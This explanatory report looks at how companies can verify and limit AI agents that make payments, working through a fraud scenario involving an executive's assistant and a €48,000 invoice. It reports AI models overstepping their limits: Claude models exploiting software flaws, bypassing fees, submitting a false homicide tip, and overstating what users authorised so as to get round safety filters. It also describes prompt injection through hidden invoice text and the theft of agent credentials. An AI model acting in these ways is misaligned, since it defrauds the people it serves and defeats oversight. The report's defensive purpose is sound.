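An officer who rejected every labelled video would block Dana's avatar and accept the fake from the more careful fraudster. A more useful label would state that the manufacturer made the video with AI and that Dana approved it, and would carry a signature from a key the officer already associates with the manufacturer. The label would also identify who is responsible if the avatar gets something wrong.

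The approval also has to fit the request. Dana may have authorised her avatar to present quarterly results but not to ask for money. The signature on a video request for payment "today" will still be valid next month, so the request should identify the invoice and include the date.

### Disclosure rules in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) distinguishes the duties of providers, which develop AI systems, from those of deployers, which use them.

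| Who | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Provider | Ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| Provider | Mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can read |
| Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest |

The EU amended the timetable shortly before the rules took effect. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December, now past, to comply with the marking rule. Content in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark, according to COBALT, another law firm. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, says breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up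 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If Dana's assistant writes to the officer directly, its provider probably has to ensure the officer knows it is an AI system. The duty is less clear if the assistant drafts an email and Dana sends it. Her company probably doesn't have to label the text, because a private payment request isn't published to inform the public. The provider's machine-readable mark may be lost or hard to detect, since copying plain text into a new email discards the metadata, and a few sentences contain little text for a watermark detector to analyse. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to state on whose authority the assistant is writing.

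### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and let users add a visible one. They must also provide a free tool for detecting content from their own systems. The hidden disclosure identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, but not the user. AB 853 also adds duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028.

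The act doesn't cover text, so it would not apply to Dana's email. An older California law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. That law probably doesn't cover a private email about an invoice.

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. The measures cover text as well as images, audio and video. Services must add visible or audible labels in many cases, and must put a hidden label identifying the service provider in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these hidden labels and warn users about content that is, or may be, AI-generated. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

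A user in China can ask a service for content without a visible label. The service must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep records for at least six months. Those records could help the police trace someone who ordered a fake Dana, but the finance officer can't consult them before paying. AI Identity also lists a ban on using virtual humans to bypass authentication among China's draft rules. The ban would apply to an impersonator who used an avatar to pass an identity check, even if the avatar carried an accurate AI label.

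## Confirmation through a second channel

Even when a request carries a valid signature, the finance officer may need to ask Dana whether she wants the payment. The officer has to ask through a channel other than email, because anyone who controls Dana's mailbox can also answer messages sent to it. Security specialists call this out-of-band confirmation.

### Call-backs, code words and second approvers

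A call-back takes a few minutes:

1. The officer puts the payment on hold and ignores any phone number in the email.
2. They look up Dana's number in a company record that is older than the request.
3. They call it and ask for Dana herself, not her assistant.
4. They ask which payments she is expecting, so that she has to name the supplier and the amount. "Did you send this?" is too easy to answer with a yes.
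5. They note the number, the time and her answer, then release or refuse the payment.

The number is better evidence than the voice, which a fraudster can clone. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency's rules for logging in to online services, prohibits systems from using voice comparison to recognise people.

A code word adds some protection. Dana and the officer agree on one in person, the officer asks for it during the call, and they replace it after each use in case someone overheard. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2024), recommends a secret word to families as a defence against impersonation, and companies can use one too. The word has to stay out of emails, notes and calendars, where Dana's assistant could find it. Dana must also be the one to say it, because an officer who asks "Is it still 'heron'?" would reveal the word to an impostor.

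With two-person approval, the officer prepares the payment, a colleague checks the evidence from scratch, and the bank sends the money only after both have approved it from their own accounts. This protects the company against a single deceived or dishonest employee. It adds little protection if the colleague approves because the officer already has, or if both call the same number and reach the same fraudster.

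### How an agent can request approval

Software can also send Dana a prompt on a device that she has registered. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, set out a standard way to do this, known as CIBA. Dana's assistant could use it as follows:

1. The assistant identifies itself to the company's login service and asks for Dana's approval.
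2. The service replies immediately with an identifier for the request and a time limit.
3. The service sends a prompt to Dana's phone. She proves who she is, for example with a fingerprint, and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the service gives the assistant an access token.
5. The assistant sends the token to the payment system with its payment request.

The first message might look like this, without the assistant's own credentials and with one long line split in two:

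```
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: login.manufacturer.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=openid%20payments&login_hint=dana.ruiz&
binding_message=K7Q4&requested_expiry=600
```

The login service replies:

```
{ "auth_req_id": "1c26...", "expires_in": 600, "interval": 5 }
```

Dana has 600 seconds to respond. The assistant can ask for the result every five seconds ("poll" mode), wait for a message telling it to collect the result ("ping") or have the service deliver the tokens directly ("push"). In poll mode it gets one of these answers:

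| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `authorization_pending` | Dana hasn't responded yet |
| `access_denied` | Dana refused |
| `expired_token` | The time ran out, so the assistant must start again |
| Tokens | Dana approved. The request identifier no longer works |

South considers CIBA well suited to agents because they can get on with other work while they wait.

But the scope "payments" is as broad as the ordinary OAuth scopes described earlier, so a misled assistant could obtain Dana's approval for one payment and use the token for another. It would be safer for the payment system to send the CIBA request itself, using the details of the payment it is about to make. The assistant then couldn't choose how to describe the payment to Dana and would never receive the token.

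The code K7Q4 is a "binding message". It should appear both on Dana's phone and where the request started, so she can check that they match. NIST no longer accepts this kind of comparison for logins, because people approve without comparing. Some attackers exploit this by sending repeated prompts until the victim approves one to make them stop. NIST instead requires the person to transfer a code between the two channels. For instance, the officer could read Dana a six-digit code during the call-back, and she would type it into the prompt.

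CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted prompts, a secret "user code" that Dana must supply before the service will contact her phone. But the software making the request has to ask her for the code each time and isn't allowed to store it, so an assistant working while Dana is in a meeting can't use it. Limiting the number of prompts, as NIST recommends, is more practical.

### What a passkey adds

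A fraudster can steal a code even if Dana's phone is safe. Suppose the fraudster starts to log in as Dana on the company's real website, which sends her a code. She enters it on a fake page at manufactuer.example, the misspelt domain from the earlier example, and the fraudster passes it to the real site within seconds. IC3 (2025) advises people never to give a two-factor code to anyone by email, text or messaging app, but Dana thinks she is just logging in.

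A passkey prevents this. It is a private key for one website. After Dana unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, her device uses it to sign a fresh random challenge. Her browser chooses the key by the site's domain name. At manufactuer.example it finds no matching key, so the fraudster gets no signature, even if Dana doesn't notice the misspelling.

The fingerprint, PIN or button press also makes it harder for software to use the key without Dana's knowledge. NIST calls this "authentication intent". A face scan alone may not establish intent, because a phone's camera can capture her face while she is doing something else.

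Some passkeys sync between devices through a cloud account, so a copy could end up on a computer that the assistant controls. A separate hardware key that Dana has to touch is safer.

A fraudster can still deceive Dana about the supplier, as with signed mandates. An ordinary passkey login signs only the challenge, so the payment system must link that challenge to the exact payment.

### When the assistant answers the phone

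All of these methods depend on the second channel being independent of the first. Dana's assistant may read her email, answer her phone and reply to her messages. If hidden text in an invoice has misled it, the officer could receive a confirming email, chat message and call in Dana's voice, all from the software that made the request. The assistant could do this without lying, because it did send the request and may correctly report that it believes Dana wants the payment.

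The effect on the risk can be large. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a fraudster controls Dana's email and a 1% chance that a fraudster controls her phone. If these are independent, the chance that both are compromised is:

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

Now let the assistant run both channels, with a 0.5% chance that a fraudster has compromised it. Both channels fail if the assistant is compromised, or if it isn't but the fraudster gets into each channel separately:

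0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0002) = 0.0052, or 0.52%

The risk is about 26 times higher. Halving the phone's risk to 0.5% would only reduce the total from 0.52% to 0.51%, because nearly all of the risk comes from the assistant. If Dana stopped the assistant from answering her phone but let it keep access to her email, the total would fall to about 0.025%.

These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever two channels share a weak point. For example, Dana's email and company chat may use the same password. Shapira and colleagues' agents, Doug and Mira, made this mistake when they checked Andy's identity through an account he had supposedly lost.

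NIST accepts a second channel on the same phone as the first if the phone doesn't pass information between them without the user's participation. An assistant that can read Dana's email and also tap "Approve" on her phone breaks that condition.

| Second channel | Thief in Dana's mailbox | Thief with Dana's phone number | Misled assistant that handles email, calls and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the email | Fails | Works | Fails |
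| Company chat | Fails if it shares the email password | Usually works | Fails |
| Call to Dana's mobile | Works | Fails | Fails if the assistant answers |
| Hardware passkey that Dana must touch | Works | Works | Works if she sees accurate payment details |
| Conversation in person | Works | Works | Works |

NIST forbids email as an out-of-band channel for logging in.

### Stolen numbers and changed records

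In a SIM swap, a fraudster persuades or bribes a phone company employee to move Dana's number to a SIM card that the fraudster holds. Her phone loses its connection. If an officer then calls the correct number, the call reaches the fraudster, who may also have a clone of her voice.

IC3 (2026) lists 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025 and 24,768 about business email compromise, which is fraud that uses hacked or imitated business accounts. This suggests that call-backs to mobile numbers still work against most email fraudsters, though the comparison is rough because a victim may not know that a SIM swap was involved. NIST restricts the use of the phone network for login codes and recommends checking for signs such as a recent SIM change or a number moved to another provider, but a finance officer normally can't see these signs. Calling Dana through a company app on her work laptop avoids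 the phone company.

It can be easier for a fraudster to change the company's records than to take over someone's phone number. Suppose a fraudster writes to the IT department as Dana on Monday and gives a new mobile number. When the payment request arrives on Friday, the officer follows the procedure, calls the number on file and reaches the fraudster.

NIST treats a new phone number as a new means of logging in, subject to its own rules, and a company should be just as careful. It could confirm each change through the old number or in person, and wait two weeks before using a new number for payment checks. Dana's assistant shouldn't be able to edit the record. The same applies to suppliers' phone numbers and bank accounts.

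### Pressure to skip the call

The email might say that Dana is boarding a flight, can't take calls and will lose the contract unless the money arrives today. This could be true, but it is also what a fraudster would write. The officer shouldn't have to decide whether to risk annoying the chief executive, so the company should have a rule that nobody, including Dana, can waive the check. Dana should announce the rule herself and, ideally, thank the first person who enforces it against her.

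The company also needs a plan for when Dana really is unreachable. It can name a deputy with authority to approve such payments. The deputy may not know what Dana wants, but can decide whether the company should pay. If the deputy is unavailable too, the company holds the payment, and it never treats an unanswered call or an expired prompt as approval.

### Why frequent prompts stop working

If Dana had to confirm every payment, she might soon approve them without reading them. The best recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, which often ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users were careless.

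In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Finance staff might well be more careful with €48,000. But two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% of bad requests would catch only about 25% between them (1 − 0.864²), so adding a second approver would not make up for inattention.

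*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals. The researchers had no direct measure of its quality, but they think the fall in comments fits declining attention better.

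They also found that the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. A slow approval is therefore not necessarily careful, because the request may have been waiting in a queue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends looking at rejection rates as well as approval times, and testing reviewers with harmless but incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. The manufacturer could occasionally send Dana a prompt for a fictitious payment and see whether she refuses it.

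Poor prompts also make confirmation less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do; some cases involved both. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users who see only "Allow this action?" are essentially guessing.

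A useful payment prompt would show the supplier, the amount, the bank account and whether the company has paid that account before. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when an action is hard to reverse.

The other remedy is to ask less often. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage when a question seems worth their time, though they may just have had more opinions about plans. *AI Identity* expresses doubt that human consent through CIBA can keep up with the number of requests that autonomous agents make. South proposes letting routine actions through and using CIBA only for unusual ones.

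### Deciding which requests to check

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × e × L > c

Here p is the chance that the request is fraudulent, e is the share of frauds that the check would catch, L is the amount the company would lose after any recovery, and c is the cost of the check, including staff time and the average cost of delay.

If a check costs €40 and catches 80% of frauds, it is worth making when L is greater than €50 ÷ p. The fraud rates below are only illustrative.

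| Type of request | Chance of fraud | Check payments above |
|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier, same bank account as before | 0.02% | €250,000 |
| Average request | 0.2% | €25,000 |
| New supplier or new bank account | 2% | €2,500 |

One limit for all payments would therefore be a poor rule, because it would send Dana many prompts about regular suppliers and miss smaller payments to new ones. Some requests that move no money also need a check. Adding a supplier to the approved list or changing a phone number can allow many later payments, so L should include the losses from them.

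IC3 puts losses from business email compromise in 2025 at $3 billion, or roughly $121,000 per complaint. A few very large thefts may account for much of that average, and the figures don't measure how many frauds a call-back would have stopped.

For a €48,000 payment to a new supplier, the check costs €40 and prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × €48,000 = €768. If constant prompts wore Dana down until she caught only 5% of frauds, as the testers did late in their sessions, the benefit would fall to €48, barely more than the check costs.

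If waiting until tomorrow would stop a production line and cost €2,000, a slow check would cost more than it was expected to save. The officer should then look for a faster check, such as a prompt to Dana's phone or a call to her deputy, rather than pay without checking. They should also get the €2,000 estimate from the factory, not from the email.

### Calling about the €48,000

The officer holds the payment, calls Dana on a number that has been on file for years and asks to speak to her personally.

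| Actual sender | Dana's likely answer | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | "Yes, Harlow Castings, €48,000." | Checks the supplier before paying |
| Assistant within its authority | "I don't know that invoice. Let me look." | Waits while she checks, then pays if she agrees |
| Assistant misled or overreaching | "I don't want that paid." | Refuses, and asks IT to suspend the assistant |
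| Impersonator | "I never asked for that." | Refuses, and reports the email |

Dana may not be able to tell an authorised assistant from a misled one by her first reaction, because she has an assistant so that she doesn't need to follow every invoice. She has to look at the order before she answers.

Her "yes" also doesn't put Harlow on the approved list. The finance department still has to vet the company, and someone should call Harlow on a number from an independent source to confirm its bank account, because Dana may want to buy the castings and still have received a fraudster's account number.

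## Genuine credentials behind unauthorised actions

Suppose the €48,000 request carries the assistant's valid signature, but Dana tells the officer on the phone that she doesn't want the payment made. Hidden text in an invoice may have misled the assistant. A fraudster may have stolen its credential and sent the request himself. Or the assistant may have gone beyond its instructions without any outside influence.

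The finance department's approved list stops the payment in all three cases, because Harlow Castings isn't on it. The company still has to find the cause, since the next request may name an approved supplier, and each cause needs a different remedy. Replacing the assistant's key shuts out a thief, but a misled assistant will sign its next bad request with the new key. The signature is the same in every case, so the IT department has to look at other records to find the cause.

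| Evidence | Misled assistant | Stolen credential | Assistant exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the request | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Operator's log of the assistant's requests | Contains the request | Probably has no such request | Contains the request |
| Material the assistant had read | Includes planted instructions | Irrelevant | No planted instructions |
| Origin of the request | The usual servers | Often an unfamiliar server | The usual servers |
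| First response | Isolate the invoice and find out which other agents read it | Cancel the credential | Remove the permission it misused |

These signs are not conclusive. A thief who logs in to the assistant's account leaves entries in the operator's log, just as Dana would. An honest invoice also contains a request for payment, so an assistant can exceed its instructions by paying one from an unapproved supplier, even though nobody tried to mislead it.

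### Misled by an invoice

An AI model receives Dana's instructions and the text of the invoice as one sequence of words, and has to distinguish the instructions it should follow from the material it should only read. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in that material. NIST also calls this "agent hijacking" and says agents may encounter it in places such as emails, websites and code repositories. If the attack on Dana's assistant works, the assistant prepares the payment and signs it with its own key, so the fraudster doesn't need to forge anything.

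Programmers met a similar problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, on a shared commercial machine. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

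Dana's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. The author of the invoice chooses the payee, and the assistant supplies Dana's authority to pay. Hardy's remedy was to have users hand over a permission with the file name, so that the compiler would use the user's authority for that file instead of its own authority. The approved list works similarly for payments, because an invoice can direct money only to a payee whom someone with the right authority has already accepted. But almost any sentence the assistant reads might redirect it, whereas the compiler could be misled only about a file name.

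The best current models resist most of these attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* leaderboard tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks based on real incidents. It is undated but includes models from late 2026.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
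| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises its attacks as the most successful available, so an average malicious invoice would probably succeed less often. But even a low success rate can be enough for a fraudster. One who sent an invoice to 1,000 companies whose assistants failed 2.4% of the time could expect 24 of them to comply.

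An attacker's success also depends on what the agent is doing and how many times the attacker can try. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt had worked in 78.6% of cases by the 200th try. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have worked, so some test cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

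*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that the success rate of single attack attempts on computer-use tasks had fallen to 0.43% by Mythos Preview, a later model. Fable 5.2 is newer, yet 10% of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against it. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and attacks differ, but a low rate against one set of attacks is a poor predictor of the rate against another.

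Dana may not notice when an attack works. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing. At least one attack succeeded against every model, so an assistant's own summary of its morning's work is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) is the research paper behind the competition, whose organisers gave the attack data to the AI companies so that they could strengthen their models.

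Some deceptions don't need hidden instructions. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark, but reports that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A fraudster might write "Dana approved this yesterday", much as the false Chris gave orders under the owner's name.

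### Stolen tokens and keys

Suppose Dana's assistant writes its bearer token to an error log, and a contractor who can read the log uses the token to send the €48,000 request himself. The token identifies Dana and her assistant, so the payment system records the assistant as the sender.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let a malicious project folder send out the user's Anthropic keys before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. Companies often make a leak worse by sharing credentials, because an investigator then cannot tell which agent or thief used a key. *AI Identity* cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys.

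Tying the token to a private key makes a copied token useless on its own. An OAuth extension called DPoP does this as follows:

1. When the assistant requests a token, it proves that it holds a private key. The authorisation server puts a hash of the matching public key in the token.
2. For each request, the assistant signs a short proof that contains the web address, the method, the time and a random identifier.
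3. The payment system checks the signature on the proof, then checks that the public key matches the hash in the token.

The contractor who found the token in the log can't produce the DPoP proof. But the proof doesn't cover the payee or the amount, so the assistant still needs to sign the request body.

The protection depends on where the private key is stored. If it is in an ordinary file, someone who copies the assistant's whole disk gets both the key and the token. A security chip can store the key without ever releasing it, so a copy of the disk doesn't include the key.

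| What the fraudster has | Bearer token | Token tied to a key in a file | Token tied to a key in a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Can use it | Can't use it | Can't use it |
| A copy of everything on the disk | Can use it | Can use it | Can't use it |
| Control of the running computer | Can use it | Can use it | Can use it until he loses control |

A credential vault protects against the first two kinds of theft in a similar way, but not against requests from a misled assistant. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter arrangement. A custodian holds the credentials, the user approves a standardised description of one operation, and the custodian carries out only that operation. A misled assistant could ask the custodian to pay Harlow, but the custodian would refuse unless Dana had approved that payment.

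### Attestation and identical copies

The payment system might also want proof that the assistant is running on approved software and that nobody has tampered with it. Hardware attestation can provide this:

1. As the computer starts, its security chip records a hash of each piece of software that loads.
2. The payment system sends the computer a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the number and the recorded hashes with a private key that never leaves it.
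4. The payment system uses the chip maker's certificate to check the signature, then compares the hashes with those of approved software.

Passing the check shows that a genuine chip has reported loading this exact software. The random number shows that the report is recent, although the software may have been running for weeks. If the chip also lets only the approved software use the assistant's signing key, a thief running a modified version can't sign requests with that key. This assumes that the chip is secure and its maker is trustworthy.

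As with SPIFFE certificates, hidden text in an invoice doesn't change the attestation result, because the invoice is not part of the software. *AI Identity* describes such checks as covering "the container and not the content". The company could include the assistant's standing instructions in the hash to expose unauthorised edits, but it would then have to approve a new hash after every legitimate edit. Even with the same model and instructions, an AI agent can respond differently to the same input, so attestation can't establish what the assistant will do next. It also provides no information about what Dana wants.

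If the assistant relies on a model that runs on an AI company's computers, attestation of the manufacturer's server covers only the program that calls the model, and the AI company would have to attest to the rest.

An AI company can run thousands of identical assistants with the same hashes, so if one of its customers is a fraudster, the hashes cannot distinguish that customer's assistant from the others. Each assistant needs its own key, and *AI Identity* argues that nobody can ensure an agent is the only copy without tying it to hardware.

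Mistakes can create copies too. Suppose the IT department restores Dana's assistant from last night's backup on a new server while the original is still running. Both copies have the same key, memory and list of unpaid invoices, so both pay an approved supplier €48,000. Each request has its own nonce, and neither is a replay. Keeping the key in the first server's chip would have stopped the second copy from signing. The payment system could also have caught the error by refusing to pay the same invoice number twice.

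Separate keys should not mean separate budgets. As with several payment providers, the spending of all the copies should count towards one limit.

### Going beyond instructions unprompted

An agent can also misuse its authority when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a fee or token that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to get around a web tool's limits.

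On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated test in which it had to invent tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website didn't contain a description of the killer.

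Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, enter personal details or send anything destructive, but had not banned it from filling in forms in general. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

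If the model had signed its web requests, the signature would have been valid and correctly identified Anthropic's software. It would not have revealed that the sighting was invented, but it could have shown the police that an AI agent had sent the tip and which company to call.

A gap in the instructions allowed the false tip, but most of the behaviour in the report is what Anthropic calls "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in one case Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

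Dana's assistant would have a serious fault if it persisted when a control blocked its task. Suppose she tells it to get Harlow paid today, forgetting that Harlow isn't an approved supplier. The assistant should report the obstacle and stop. If it persisted, it might add Harlow to the list, if it had access, or tell the officer that Dana had agreed to an exception. Such a false claim has a precedent. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model got around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Even if such cases are rare, an officer who accepts the assistant's own account of its authority would have no defence against them.

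How often agents overreach depends heavily on the setting, and Rijo notes that the October report doesn't give a rate. Rashidi cites a measurement in which coding agents' harmless but out-of-scope actions reached 17.1% under realistic instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations. But the testers had asked it to break into a simulated network, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. After reviewing similar incidents, Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The nine runs are a poor guide to how an invoice assistant would behave, though they show how far an agent may go to complete a task.

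Steps that an agent takes without being asked can also be useful. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) described giving Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and asking it to look for the cause in the code. He came back to find it opening browser windows to examine the fault, which he hadn't asked it to do. A rule against every step the user doesn't mention would have blocked this too. Whether an agent has overreached depends partly on what its principal would have accepted, and a credential can record only the parts of that which the principal thought of beforehand.

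### Limiting what a bad request can do

Since none of these failures can be fully prevented, the company also needs to limit the damage from a bad request. The simplest way is to give the assistant less authority. A token that covers three named suppliers for a week is less useful to a thief or the author of a malicious invoice than one that covers every supplier for a year. Rashidi describes a system that withdraws each permission as soon as the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it.

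Narrow permissions are hard to set in advance because an agent chooses many of its steps as it works. South sees a conflict between approving a flexible agent's actions beforehand and granting it only the authority it needs. If Dana permits too little, the assistant keeps interrupting her for approval, and she may start approving its requests without reading them.

Limits work best when the recipient enforces them. Rashidi writes that an attacker who takes over a model gains nothing if the system that would execute the model's actions refuses them. In one study he reviews, software checked each action against a strict policy before the agent could carry it out, and attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to zero. The result assumes that attackers can't tamper with the checking software.

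A list of what is allowed is a safer limit than a list of what is forbidden, which fails whenever its author overlooks something. Another of the studies examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. The finance department's list names the suppliers it accepts, so it blocks a fraudster's newly registered company even if nobody has heard of it.

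A different approach is to separate untrusted text from instructions. Zhou and Zhang argue that information can influence an agent's decision without gaining the authority to approve anything. For example, one component could read the invoice and return only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. A second component would prepare the payment from Dana's instructions and take the bank account from the company's records. It would never see the rest of the invoice, so hidden text saying "pay this at once" would not reach it.

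This would stop many injections, but a false amount would still get through because the first component is supposed to return an amount. Someone has to compare the amount with the order. The separation is also harder to maintain when documents contain legitimate instructions, as when Dana emails "follow the payment steps in the attached contract".

Logs help the company find the cause afterwards, if someone reads them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false police tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. A useful log for Dana's assistant would record what it read, what Dana told it, which credential it used and what it sent. Separate software should write the log, since a hijacked or persistent agent might leave things out. If the finance department compares its records with the operator's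 log every day, a request that appears only in the finance records will point to a stolen credential.

Reversible actions allow time for this. Rashidi reviews systems that save a computer's state before an agent acts and restore it if something goes wrong. One of them reversed every failed action in its designers' tests. The finance department can't undo a bank transfer to a fraudster this way, but it can make the assistant's payments reversible for a while by holding each one until the next morning. The delay does little harm for most invoices. The police tip left Anthropic's control when the model submitted it, so any pause had to come before submission.

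### What identity is good for without intent

*AI Identity* argues that a credential which verifies what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do. The examples support this, but the same is true of people. Companies let accountants make payments even though a staff badge doesn't prove they are honest, but give each one a limit and require a second signature above it. Those controls work only if the company can tell its accountants apart, and the assistant's €50,000 limit likewise depends on the finance department knowing which requests come from the assistant.

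Spending caps and approved lists work well when a rule can describe the harm, such as an excessive amount or an unknown payee. They are much weaker when the harmful act looks permissible. If an approved supplier inflates an invoice from €28,000 to €48,000, the assistant can pay it without breaking any limit. The police form accepted text from anyone, and only a check of the content, not a cap or an approved list, could have distinguished an invented memory from a real one.

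Identity also helps to assign responsibility, although a signature is only a starting point. If a thief used the assistant's key, investigators would trace the signature to Dana's company, which would need the operator's log to show that the assistant never sent the request. If the assistant did send it, the credential shows who delegated the authority and what the limits were. The law may not settle who should bear the loss. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate. Until that changes, the manufacturer would be wise to use its contract with the operator to settle who pays for losses caused by a misled assistant, a stolen key or an assistant that ignores its limits.

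## Adoption by those who sign and those who check

Harlow Castings has no contract with the company that runs Dana's assistant, so it has to judge an order by whatever evidence comes with it. In late 2026 that evidence rarely includes a signature.

### Few agents sign

Arkose Labs, which protects websites against fraud and bots, studied logins, registrations, checkouts and similar steps on its customers' sites from July to September 2026. It judged 77.4% of AI agent sessions to be legitimate, but 97.7% of those included no verified disclosure of identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). The other 2.3% carried a valid Web Bot Auth signature, which ties a web request to the agent's operator (Hinton, 2026, *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are*).

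ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions, and no other agent signed at scale. If nearly all the signatures came from ChatGPT agent, it accounted for only about 3% of legitimate agent sessions (2.3 ÷ 78.4). The overall signing rate of 2.3% is low mainly because people were using other agents. Even when a visitor claims to be ChatGPT agent, a website can't treat a missing signature as proof of an impostor, because more than a fifth of the agent's sessions lacked one.

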